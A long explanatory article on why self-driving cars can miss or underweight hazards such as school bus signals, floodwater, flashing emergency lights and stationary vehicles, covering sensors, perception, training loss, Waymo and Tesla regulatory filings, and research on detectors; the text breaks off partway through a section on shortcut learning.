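# How self-driving cars weigh hazards, and why they can fail to respond to school buses, unusual markings and everyday objects

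## How a self-driving car turns what it sees into a decision

In a self-driving car, computers steer, brake, accelerate and watch the road without help from anyone on board. Engineers call the hardware and software that do this an automated driving system, or ADS. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard engineering vocabulary for the subject, limits the term to systems that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, which excludes a feature that keeps a car in its lane while a person supervises. The standard has six levels, from 0 to 5. Driverless taxis are Level 4, which means the car handles everything itself, including its own breakdowns, but only in certain places and conditions.

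Those places and conditions make up the car's operational design domain (ODD). They include weather, geography, time of day and types of road, according to *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to the driverless-taxi company Waymo. A company can change the domain when it finds a problem. NHTSA says Waymo learned that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, and by 20 April 2026 had tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a proper repair. Waymo also restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fault that could let cars enter closed construction zones at speed, according to another NHTSA letter.

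Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and has since driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Most of the detailed public evidence on how self-driving cars misjudge hazards comes from Waymo's filings with NHTSA; other developers have disclosed less.

### From sensors to steering

Waymo (2020) reduced the driver's job to four questions: "Where am I?", "What's around me?", "What will happen next?" and "What should I do?" An automated driving system (ADS) works through much the same questions many times a second.

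A self-driving car starts with data from its sensors. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the shape and distance of whatever they hit. Radar measures speed and keeps working in rain and fog. Cameras capture colour and text, so the car can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents the three as complementary, and the company's Jaguar I-PACE taxis carry 29 cameras each. When the car meets a school bus, lidar can outline a large box with a flat plate sticking out of its side, and radar can establish that the box is not moving, but only the cameras can detect the colour of the lamps. Waymo lists school buses among the things that colour helps its cars to spot.

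The car also carries a detailed map, which Waymo's staff drew up before service began. The ADS matches this map against live sensor data to work out exactly where the car is. Waymo describes the map as a "prior", meaning information the system has before it senses the road. The map can include permanent stop signs but not the ones that swing out from the side of a bus.

The next stage, perception, turns the sensor data into a list of objects, signals and road features. An entry might amount to "school bus, stationary, 40 metres ahead, red lights flashing". Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the output as objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, together with "embeddings", which are strings of numbers that a neural network uses to summarise a scene. Embeddings have no fixed meaning for a human reader, so an engineer can read only part of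 the output.

The prediction system estimates what everyone else in the scene will do over the next few seconds. There may be hundreds of objects, and the system works out several possible paths for each road user. These predictions depend heavily on how the perception system has labelled each one, because a cyclist moves differently from a lorry. The planner then compares possible manoeuvres and picks one. According to a summary of a Waymo researcher's account by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, this means choosing turns, acceleration and steering. The planner has to balance avoiding collisions, obeying the law, making progress and giving passengers a smooth ride. In Waymo's cars, a separate layer of software then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. How much that layer catches will depend on where it gets its information about the scene.

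Sometimes a driverless car also receives information or advice from a person elsewhere, who does not steer it. This is called remote assistance. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus, sent a remote agent a query about the bus's signals, received the wrong answer and drove on.

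These stages need not be separate software components. In Waymo's current design, one part of a large model quickly combines the sensor data, while a slower part, a vision-language model trained on both pictures and text, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a third component, which makes predictions and generates the car's possible paths. Waymo illustrates the slower part's role with the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes around it may be clear, so the geometry of the scene gives no reason to stop, but a sensible driver would turn round or take another street.

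Some companies go further and build an end-to-end model, one trained network that maps sensor data to a driving path with few or no hand-written stages between. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among them. Waymo objects that nobody can easily see how such a network reached a decision, and that it needs outside guardrails. Axios cautions that the safety standards Waymo wants everyone to adopt also favour Waymo, which has the longest head start. An engineer investigating a failure in a staged system can check whether the bus was on the object list, but a pure end-to-end model may have no such list.

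### Three meanings of "paying attention"

When a self-driving car drives past a hazard, the complaint that it was not paying attention can refer to three faults. The car may have failed to detect the object. It may have detected the object without recognising what it meant, for example by mistaking a school bus's stop arm for bodywork. Or it may have recognised the object correctly but given it too little decision weight, which is how much a recognised object or rule changes the manoeuvre the car chooses.

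The industry uses one phrase, "object and event detection and response", for all of these steps. Law Insider's *Object and event detection and response definition* reproduces one definition, which covers detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, then preparing and executing a response. That scope is sensible for a regulation, but a term that covers every step is not much help in finding a fault.

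A self-driving car might hit a chain across a car park entrance because its sensors miss the chain, because it detects a thin horizontal object but classes it as something harmless, or because it identifies the chain but its planner underrates the hazard. These collisions look the same from outside, where only the car's movement is visible, but they need very different repairs. Missed chains might call for better sensing or more pictures of chains in the training data, but if the planner underrates the chain, the planner itself has to change, and more pictures won't fix it.

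Even the manufacturer's own account may not establish whether a car failed to detect a hazard or detected it and responded badly. After its cars hit chains and gates, Waymo had to file a defect report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, in which it attributed the collisions to how the car detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". The flooding case is clearer. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. Detection had worked, at least in part, but the car did not change its driving enough in response.

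A car that slows or stops for a hazard has probably detected something, but its movements reveal little more. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that first stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it. No bystander could have told whether the software had lost track of the bus's signals, misread them or overridden them.

### What the signals on a school bus mean

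American school buses carry a set of signals found on no other vehicle. They typically have eight lamps, according to *State Laws on School Bus Passing* (2024), a review by Wright, Smith and colleagues for NHTSA. Four flash amber to warn that the bus is about to stop, and four flash red once it has stopped and children are getting on or off. When the red lamps flash, a stop sign called the stop arm swings out from the bus's left side, where passing traffic can see it.

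*Standard No. 131; School bus pedestrian safety devices*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a school bus's stop arm to be a red octagon at least 450 millimetres across with the word STOP in white capitals. The arm must extend automatically whenever the bus's red signal lamps come on, although the bus may have an override switch within the driver's reach. The arm must also have a reflective surface, its own red lamps or both, so two arms that meet the standard can look quite different at dusk. Any lamps on the arm must flash alternately, at 60 to 120 flashes a minute.

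Many buses also have a crossing arm, which NHTSA calls a crossing control arm. This long bar swings forward from the right end of the front bumper and, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, keeps children from crossing too close to the bus, where the driver might not see them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Title 92* requires the arm to reach at least five feet. School Transportation News' *Crossing Arms* lists 25 states that did not require one as of January 2019, so an ADS cannot treat a missing arm as a sign that no children are nearby.

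Drivers must by law slow and prepare to stop when a school bus's amber lights flash, stop when the red lights flash, and stay stopped until the red lights are off and the stop arm is back in. In 1934 the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for state traffic laws, only required drivers to pass a stopped school bus at no more than 10 miles an hour. A later version required them to stop but then let them drive on, and further revisions required them to remain stopped. A car that stops for a bus and then drives past the extended arm is doing what the stop-then-go rule allowed, but American states abandoned that rule long ago.

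Which drivers must stop for a stopped school bus depends on the road. Wright and colleagues compared the laws of 54 jurisdictions (the 50 states, the District of Columbia and three territories) as of April 2022. All 54 required drivers approaching from behind the bus to stop on every kind of road. On divided roads, which have a median between the two directions, 40 jurisdictions let oncoming drivers continue, five made them stop, and nine made them stop only if the road had fewer than four lanes. On undivided roads, 42 jurisdictions always required oncoming drivers to stop, and the other 12 excused them on wider roads. *Reducing the Illegal Passing of School Buses*, NHTSA's guide for local campaigns, oversimplifies these laws by stating that all states require drivers in both directions to stop on undivided roads.

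States also define a "divided" road differently. Where only a central turning lane separated the two directions, oncoming drivers in Texas had to stop for a school bus, but in Georgia they did not have to if the road was multilane. Waymo's cars have operated in both states, so the correct response to the same bus on the same kind of road could depend on which state the car was in.

### One bus, followed through the stages

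Suppose a driverless car is on a two-lane undivided road and a school bus coming the other way begins to stop. If all goes well, the cameras detect the amber lamps, perception lists a school bus that is about to stop, and the planner slows the car. When the lamps turn red and the arm swings out, perception updates the entry. Prediction now accounts for children who might step into the road from behind the bus, and the planner holds the car still until the signals are off.

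A self-driving car may have to stop for a school bus even when its own lane is completely empty. It must follow a rule that protects children who may not yet be visible, whereas most hazards are things it would hit if it kept going. Even software that is excellent at avoiding collisions gets little help from that skill here, and it can fail to account for the bus at several points in its decision.

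| Stage | How the bus could lose its effect |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Glare, darkness or a passing lorry hides the lamps and the arm. |
| Perception | The list shows an ordinary bus, or a school bus with its signals off. |
| Map and road rules | The system treats a painted turning lane as a median and applies the wrong state's exception. |
| Prediction | The system estimates that the bus is about to pull away, or is waiting for the car to move. |
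| Planner | Getting out of the bus's way counts for more than staying still. |
| Remote assistance | The adviser misreads the picture and reports that the signals are off. |

### What a recall filing contains

Much of what outsiders know about such failures comes from recalls. A recall is a formal safety defect filing with NHTSA, and for an ADS it usually means a software update that doesn't require a garage visit. The manufacturer describes the affected vehicles, defect, risk, cause, sequence of events and remedy in a standard form called the Part 573 report.

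Waymo's school bus filing of 10 December 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo explained that it designs its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses, and that a software release dated 20 August had changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. After the change, the system could classify a car waiting at a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and start it moving. This mechanism, which belongs in the prediction and planner rows of the table above, would be hard to infer from video alone.

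The same form has large gaps. Waymo left the box headed "Description of the cause" empty, though the defect description covers some of that ground. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions, but didn't say how many times its cars had met a stopped school bus. Twelve citations in a few hundred encounters would be far more alarming than twelve in a hundred thousand. NHTSA had separately asked for that number in its letter of 3 December. It also asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to 30 seconds after it, and for renderings of the car's planned paths and the movements it had predicted for others. The video and renderings could show whether the car missed a signal or gave it too little weight, but the recall form doesn't require them.

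The company under scrutiny writes the account of its own defect and repair, choosing the wording and deciding which events belong to the defect. NHTSA can require changes, as it did in the flooding recall when it told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the remedy. But the regulator largely relies on later events to judge whether a repair was enough. Waymo said that every affected car had the school bus update by 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether that update had worked. Most of the incidents under review had happened after the repair was supposedly complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

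## Seeing warning signals in glare, darkness, rain and flashing light

A self-driving car can fail to respond to a school bus at the first stage, sensing, if its sensors do not pick up the bus's lamps. Cameras, lidar and radar have different weaknesses, which come from the physics of each sensor, so software can only partly make up for them.

| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
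| Low sun | Parts of the picture turn white, and stray light washes out the rest. | Sunlight adds noise, which can shorten the range. | Almost no effect. |
| Night | Pictures are grainy or blurred. Lit lamps stand out but can swell into blobs. | Works as well as by day. | No effect. |
| Rain | Drops on the lens distort the picture, and wet roads mirror lamps. | Drops weaken the beam and return stray echoes. | Heavy rain weakens the signal. |
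| Fog | Contrast fades with distance. | The beam fades on the way out and again on the way back. | Little effect. |
| Snow | Flakes hide objects, and lying snow covers signs and markings. | Flakes return stray echoes. | Falling snow matters little, but slush on the sensor's cover can block it. |

Low sun is mainly a problem for cameras. Each pixel can register only so much light, and a pixel that faces the sun reaches its limit and records plain white. Some sunlight also scatters inside the lens and makes the rest of the picture paler, an effect called flare. The camera can shorten its exposure time (how long it gathers light for each frame), but this makes everything in shadow darker. When the sun is behind a bus, the end facing the car is in shadow, so the lamps are hard to distinguish from the glare and the bodywork can look black.

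In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA accepted that wipers may deal with general rain, headlights with darkness, and a change of exposure with light shining into a camera. It used the term "reduced visibility" only for conditions that the car cannot clear, such as airborne dust.

In fog, an object's contrast with its background is proportional to e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β measures how dense the fog is. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which contrast drops to 5%. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a camera looking at something 50 metres away still gets about 22% of the contrast, which is the square root of 5%. A lidar pulse travels 100 metres to the same object and back, so only about 5% of the light that would return in clear air reaches the sensor. Fog weakens radar far less because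 radar waves are about 4 millimetres long and fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller, so most of the signal passes straight through. Raindrops are much closer to the wavelength in size, so a downpour does weaken radar.

Combining the sensors helps because they fail for different reasons. In fog, radar can detect a large object standing in the road before the cameras can show what it is, and the car can slow down in the meantime. If, hypothetically, cameras and lidar each missed one stationary bus in 100 and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same bus only once in 10,000 times. The real benefit is smaller because heavy rain and snow degrade both cameras and lidar, so their misses are partly related.

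### Why a lamp's state is mostly a matter for cameras

Lidar and radar do little to help a car detect a school bus's warning lamps, because the bus returns almost the same echoes whether the lamps are lit or not. A car with cameras, lidar and radar therefore has several ways to detect the bus but relies almost entirely on its cameras to detect the signal to stop. The best backup for that signal is another camera with a different view or exposure time.

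Painted signs are a partial exception. Lidar records the strength of each echo as well as its timing, and the reflective sheeting on road signs returns a very strong echo, so lidar can often detect a sign and sometimes its outline. It may also detect a stop arm. At 40 metres, an arm of the minimum width, 450 millimetres, spans about 0.64 degrees. A lidar that takes a measurement every 0.1 degrees would put about six points across it, enough to suggest a plate sticking out of the bus, but at 100 metres it would put only two or three. While the amber lamps are flashing, the arm is normally still folded against the bus, so the car has only its cameras to detect that it should slow down.

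NHTSA asked Tesla how far away its system can detect an object, and how far away it can classify one, in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. The second distance matters more for a school bus, because detecting a large vehicle at 150 metres is of limited use if the car can't tell until 40 metres that the red lamps are on.

### How software decides that a lamp is flashing

A flashing lamp looks either steadily lit or switched off in any single frame, so the software needs several frames to tell that it is flashing. The software has to find the bus in each frame, locate its lamps and match them with the same lamps in earlier frames, even though the car has moved and the bus now looks bigger. It can then check each lamp's brightness over time for a regular on-and-off pattern. A neural network that takes in several frames at once may do all this without an explicit timer, but it needs the same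 information.

The numbers in this example do not describe any company's system. A stop-arm lamp flashes 90 times a minute, the middle of the range that federal rules allow, and a camera takes 30 frames a second. Each flash cycle lasts two-thirds of a second, or 20 frames, with the lamp lit in ten and dark in ten. If the software waits for two full cycles before it treats the lamp as flashing, it needs 40 frames, or about 1.3 seconds. At 30 miles an hour, the car travels about 18 metres in that time.

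Suppose the lamp is an LED that pulses 100 times a second and is lit for 2 milliseconds out of every 10. Many LEDs pulse to control their brightness, too quickly for people to notice. On a sunny day the camera might use an exposure time of 1 millisecond, which would catch some of the LED's light only about 30% of the time. The lamp would then look lit in about three of the ten frames in which it should, and its regular flashing would become an irregular flicker. An exposure longer than 8 milliseconds would always catch a pulse, but in bright sun it could turn much of the picture white.

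A school bus's warning signals are harder to see from a side street. The lamps throw most of their light along the road, so they look dimmer to a car waiting there, and the stop arm is nearly edge-on. Low sun behind the car can also light up the red lens of a lamp that is switched off. Lamps differ from bus to bus, which is one reason to record a particular city's buses, as Waymo did in Austin.

A lorry that hides the bus for one second removes 30 frames from the series, and the software must either continue from the old pattern or start counting again. It also needs a rule for how long to treat the signal as active after it last detected a lit lamp. At 60 flashes a minute, the slowest rate the rules allow, a lamp might be dark for half a second at a time, so software with a 0.3-second limit would register the end of the signal between flashes. If the limit is too long, the car keeps waiting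 after the lamps have stopped flashing, which is a false stop. The lamps flash alternately, so software that tracks both lamps in a pair can fill the gaps, but only while both are in view.

### When flashing lights hide the vehicle that carries them

Flashing lamps can also make the vehicle itself harder to detect. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied this in *PaniCar* because Teslas using Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, had hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented crashes. They tested object detectors, programs that draw a box around each object in an image and give it a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A driving system normally ignores boxes that score below some threshold, so if a car's score drops too far, the system no longer registers the car.

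The team filmed a white Honda Civic through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The Civic's red and blue emergency lights were off for the first 15 seconds and flashed for the next 15. The team ran the video through four widely used detectors: YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. With the lights off, confidence that the Civic was a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated, and fell below 0.4 in YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN. In the most extreme pair of frames, SSD's score was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. SSD's scores also fluctuated on footage from six other driver-assistance cameras and a smartphone.

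When a blue light pulsed about 1.3 times a second, as a light sensor in the laboratory confirmed, the detectors' scores rose and fell at the same rate. That is about 78 flashes a minute, well within the range for a school bus's stop arm, although Feldman and colleagues did not test school bus lamps. The effect varied considerably between lights. With the blue light, Faster R-CNN still scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames, but with the red and blue one, about a fifth of its scores were below 0.4.

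Flashing emergency lights disrupted detection more in the dark. The team filmed a grey Ford Fiesta from five metres away ten times as evening fell. With the emergency lights flashing, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence score was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in the dark. With the lights off, its confidence stayed high even at night.

Trackers are programs that link detections of the same object over time, which might help a production system get through a few bad frames. Feldman and colleagues tried three trackers on top of Faster R-CNN, and none made up for the lost detections. This also matters for reading signals, because software that times a flashing lamp has to keep track of the vehicle carrying it.

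The team then tried four existing programs for removing flare, but they did not help much. Faster R-CNN averaged 0.63 on the original test videos and no better than 0.59 after any of the four had processed them. Three of the programs also took more than 40 milliseconds per frame, too slow for a camera that delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds.

In their own remedy, Caracetamol, a filter removes the flashes from each frame, and a copy of the detector, which the team retrained on night-time pictures with artificial flashes, examines the result. The original detector still examines the original frame, so that nothing it would have found is lost, and a last step combines the two sets of detections. The table gives the results that Feldman and colleagues report for the filter plus the retrained detector on real YouTube videos of emergency vehicles.

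| Detector | Average confidence | Share of scores above 0.5 | Share of scores above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 51% → 100% | 24% → 7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 71% → 95% | 28% → 61% |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 47% → 56% | 23% → 21% |

The averages all rise, but the last column is less favorable. YOLOv3's scores bunched together in the middle, so a driving system with a strict threshold of 0.8 would have detected fewer cars after the repair than before it. For Faster R-CNN, retraining produced nearly all of the improvement, reaching 0.80 without the filter. The filter alone improved none of the three. The team measured only confidence and did not count false detections, so it is unknown how many false stops the repair might cause.

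The experiment is limited evidence about cars on the road, because the Tesla supplied only the camera and the detectors were public ones trained on a general collection of everyday photographs. Tesla's own detector may do better or worse. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they had no access to footage from the 16 crashes and could not explain why the cars' radar had not detected the parked vehicles either. A more ordinary explanation for the crashes is that the drivers weren't watching the road. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the investigation into Autopilot examined how the system kept drivers engaged, and it led to a recall in which Tesla concluded that Autopilot's controls may be insufficient in some circumstances.

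The experiments show how flashing lights could defeat a camera-based detector, but they do not show that the lights caused any of the crashes. The regulator told the researchers that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to flashing emergency lights. A car with lidar would have a second way to detect a parked fire engine, but not a second way to see its warning lights.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

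Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021 as it moved to cameras alone. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, requires a person to supervise it, so the car has to detect when its cameras no longer provide a usable view and warn the driver in time.

NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2024 after four reports of crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million cars (NHTSA, 2026).

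NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports the investigators' findings so far. In the crashes they reviewed, FSD had not recognised common conditions that were impairing its cameras, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. An image full of glare or dust may contain no recognisable object, and the software may treat the road as clear if it can't tell that the image is bad.

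On 28 June 2024, Tesla started work on an update to its detection of poor visibility. It had reported the fatal crash the day before, seven months after it happened. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said publicly that "direct photon counting", a different way of handling the camera's data, eliminates degradation from glare. In March NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released that change or which cars had it.

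NHTSA's letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026 contains 24 sets of questions, with answers due by 12 August. The agency asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. It asked why a 2024 update had turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked what Tesla had done to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether this had made the system miss more real hazards. Finally, it asked whether a number of public statements were accurate, including one on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". An engineering analysis is the last investigative step, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), so the next step should be a recall request or the end of the case.

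A count of nine crashes among millions of cars is not enough to calculate a failure rate. The monthly mileage the agency has requested would help, but mileage in fog or glare would help more. The agency also suspects there were more than nine, because gaps in Tesla's data made it hard to identify such crashes consistently.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) describes a separate inquiry into whether FSD detects and obeys traffic signals, signs and lane markings. The best-known tests involving school buses come from The Dawn Project, which campaigns against FSD. Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, also runs a company that sells software to carmakers. In a demonstration in Austin in June 2025, a Tesla using FSD repeatedly drove past a stopped school bus with its red lamps flashing and its stop arm out, and hit a child-sized mannequin that moved into its path.

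The group chose the scene and had a strong incentive to publicise failures, so its runs are evidence that this can happen but a poor guide to how often it would happen in ordinary traffic. The bus was close and its signals were on, so bad weather is unlikely to explain the failure, though the demonstration can't show which stage of the software failed.

### Water that a car detects and still enters

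Flooded roads are difficult for every sensor. Smooth water can reflect a lidar beam away from the car, leaving a gap in the data, and a camera may record a reflection of the sky. Even when the car detects water, its sensors cannot reliably measure the depth from a distance. A dangerous flood can look like a shallow puddle, and a car that stopped for every puddle would be impractical in the rain.

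On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that the storms swept the car away. Four days later Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The company left the field for the defect's cause blank, as it had in the school bus filing.

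Waymo's interim remedy used tighter weather limits and updated maps to keep cars away from places where flooding was more likely, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). It did not change how the cars respond to water.

Such restrictions work only if someone knows about the flood before the car gets there. In May, a sudden storm hit Atlanta and a Waymo carrying a journalist got stuck three times, so a 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, according to AJC (2026), the website of the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Waymo told the paper that the flooding began before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory. It then halted service in five cities after an unoccupied car drove onto a flooded road during storms on 20 May, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

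Waymo came closest to publicly describing a final remedy in September, when it started carrying passengers in San Antonio again. According to CultureMap San Antonio, the company said it had updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route, and that its weather alerts now reacted faster. Those changes would address both the car's own detection and routing and the warnings it depends on. But the press statement is much less specific than the amended recall report the regulator had asked for, and it gives no test results.

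Waymo suspended service across the Bay Area on 18 November because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several of its cars had been unable to get through flooded streets in San Francisco and had caused traffic jams. A car that blocks a street is much safer than one that floats away, and the jams may mean that the software now gives more weight to water as a hazard, but they could equally mean that the cars had driven in too far before they stopped.

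## How training data makes a model overlook both rare and everyday things

A model can fail to respond to a hazard that the camera shows clearly, because its responses depend mostly on its training data. Some hazards, such as an extended stop arm, are so rare in recorded driving that errors on them barely affect training. Engineers call such cases the long tail, meaning the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together common enough to matter. Other hazards, such as poles and parked cars, appear all the time but almost never require the driver to do anything, so the model learns not to respond to them.

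### Why errors on rare things cost so little

During training, the model makes a prediction for each example, and a formula called the loss turns its error into a number. The training program then adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. For N examples, the average is

L = (1/N) × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N)

where ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example, and so on. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a frame shows an active stop arm, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

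ℓ = −log(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and log is the natural logarithm. If p is 0.99, the loss is about 0.01, and if p is 0.1, it is about 2.3. Each example counts equally, so a rare kind of example has little effect on the average loss unless its loss is very large.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000,000 frames show an active stop arm. A model that always answers "no stop arm" is 99.97% accurate but misses every stop arm. The loss is a better measure than accuracy, but ordinary frames can dominate it too. Partway through training, a model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on every ordinary frame and only 0.1 on every stop-arm frame. The losses on ordinary frames then add up to about 10,000. Those on stop-arm frames add up to about 690, only 6% of the total, even though the model is badly wrong about every one of them.

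A fast object detector checks around 100,000 positions in each image, nearly all of them background. During training, the many small losses on easy background can add up to more than the few large losses on objects. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) identified this imbalance as the main reason fast detectors were less accurate than slower ones. The problem is worse in the sparse 3D point clouds that sensors such as lidar produce, according to *Focal Loss in 3D Object Detection* (2018).

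One remedy is to multiply the loss by a class weight α, which is larger for the rare class:

ℓ = −α log(p)

Lin and colleagues proposed another, the focal loss, which shrinks the loss on examples that the model already gets right:

ℓ = −(1 − p)^γ log(p)

The engineer chooses γ, and setting it to zero gives ordinary cross-entropy. When γ is 2, which worked best for the team, the loss falls by a factor of 100 for an example with p = 0.9, but by at most a factor of four for one with p below 0.5. In the stop-arm example, the total loss falls from about 10,000 to about 1 for ordinary frames, but only from 690 to 560 for stop-arm frames, which now account for nearly all of the loss.

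The team's detector, RetinaNet, was as fast as earlier one-stage detectors and more accurate than any existing detector. A drawback of the focal loss is that it concentrates training on whatever the model gets wrong, including frames that a person has mislabelled.

### What a heavier weight costs

A heavier weight adds no information about what a stop arm looks like. Its main effect is to lower the level of certainty at which the model reports one. Suppose a frame has a probability q of showing an active arm, given everything visible in it, and that errors on stop-arm frames count w times as much as other errors. The output that minimises the average loss is then

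wq / (wq + 1 − q)

This exceeds 50% whenever q is greater than 1/(1 + w). With equal weights, q must be above 50%, but with a weight of 9 it only has to be above 10%.

For example, the 300 stop-arm frames might include 200 with a clear view of the arm, 70 in which something partly hides it and 30 in which it is far away. Suppose 10 other frames look just like the clear views, 280 like the partly hidden arms and 2,970 like the distant ones. These numbers are invented, but some overlap like this is unavoidable.

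| Weight on stop-arm frames | Certainty needed | Arms missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 10 | 99.99% |
| 9 | 10% | 30 | 290 | 99.97% |
| 199 | 0.5% | 0 | 3,260 | 99.67% |

The model in the last row detects every stop arm, but it is less accurate than the model that detects none. A planner that acted on every false alarm would keep stopping the car unnecessarily, which can cause a crash behind it. Only better information, such as a sharper image, more varied training pictures or a longer look at the bus, reduces both missed stop arms and false alarms at once.

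### Objects that are nearly always harmless

A car passes thousands of poles, signs and parked vehicles for every one that it has to avoid. Engineers of early driver-assistance systems handled this by making the systems ignore anything that wasn't moving. Carmakers began to offer adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, in the late 1990s. Most of these systems used radar, which measured speed well but located objects only crudely because of its low angular resolution, according to *Super Cruise for everyone* (2018). Engineers had the systems disregard stationary echoes because these might come from a bridge or a sign above the road rather than a stopped car.

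Ford kept a version of that rule in its 2022 Mustang Mach-E, which has a forward camera as well as radar. Above 65 mph, the car's cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle, even one its sensors have detected, unless they have previously registered it as moving. Ford told investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that the system could mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped vehicles, and that it was concerned about how sudden, needless braking could affect surrounding traffic. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit.

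One night in February 2024, a Ford Mach-E using the company's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Mach-E nor its driver had braked. The NTSB gave the Mach-E driver's distraction as the probable cause, and the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. The module that should have stored the sensors' detections recorded nothing about the crash, so it is unclear whether the sensors missed the Honda or the software discounted it.

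A stopped vehicle can also come into view suddenly when the car in front changes lanes. In Culver City, California, in 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot was following a vehicle that changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine. According to the NTSB, the Tesla stayed in its lane, sped up and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph. Cruise control normally accelerates to its set speed once the path ahead seems clear.

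A system that responds more readily to stationary objects can also brake when there is no hazard. The Drive's *Texas Man Is Tired of His New Ford F-150 Randomly Braking* describes a pickup truck whose cruise control repeatedly braked for no apparent reason on Houston freeways, once slowing the truck by nearly 20 mph. The braking seemed to happen near overpasses and large overhead signs.

These cars all had a driver who was supposed to watch for whatever the system ignored. A driverless car has no such backup, though its lidar makes it easier to tell a bridge from a car in the lane, so it has less need for a blanket rule about what to ignore. But a trained model can learn a similar rule that nobody wrote. People in recorded drives pass poles and parked cars without braking because they have already chosen a path that avoids them. The recordings show that they did not brake, but not why. Since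 a pole in the car's path looks much like the thousands beside it, the model can learn to ignore that one too.

### Shortcuts that make a model look attentive

A model trained to imitate human drivers can use many different cues to reproduce their movements. In shortcut learning, the model relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the data but is not the reason for it. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tested how well a model could score without any view of the traffic around it.

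They replaced the images in DrivoR, a camera-based end-to-end model, with stored summaries of up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the car's position, and retrained the planner to use them. The summaries could show the road layout and how busy the place usually was, but not which cars and pedestrians were there now or whether the traffic light was red. The model also received the car's own motion and a route instruction.

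Löwens and colleagues used two standard tests. NAVSIM scores the path a model plans for the next four seconds of a real recorded scene. Bench2Drive runs much longer routes in a simulator, where the model's driving affects the situations it faces next.

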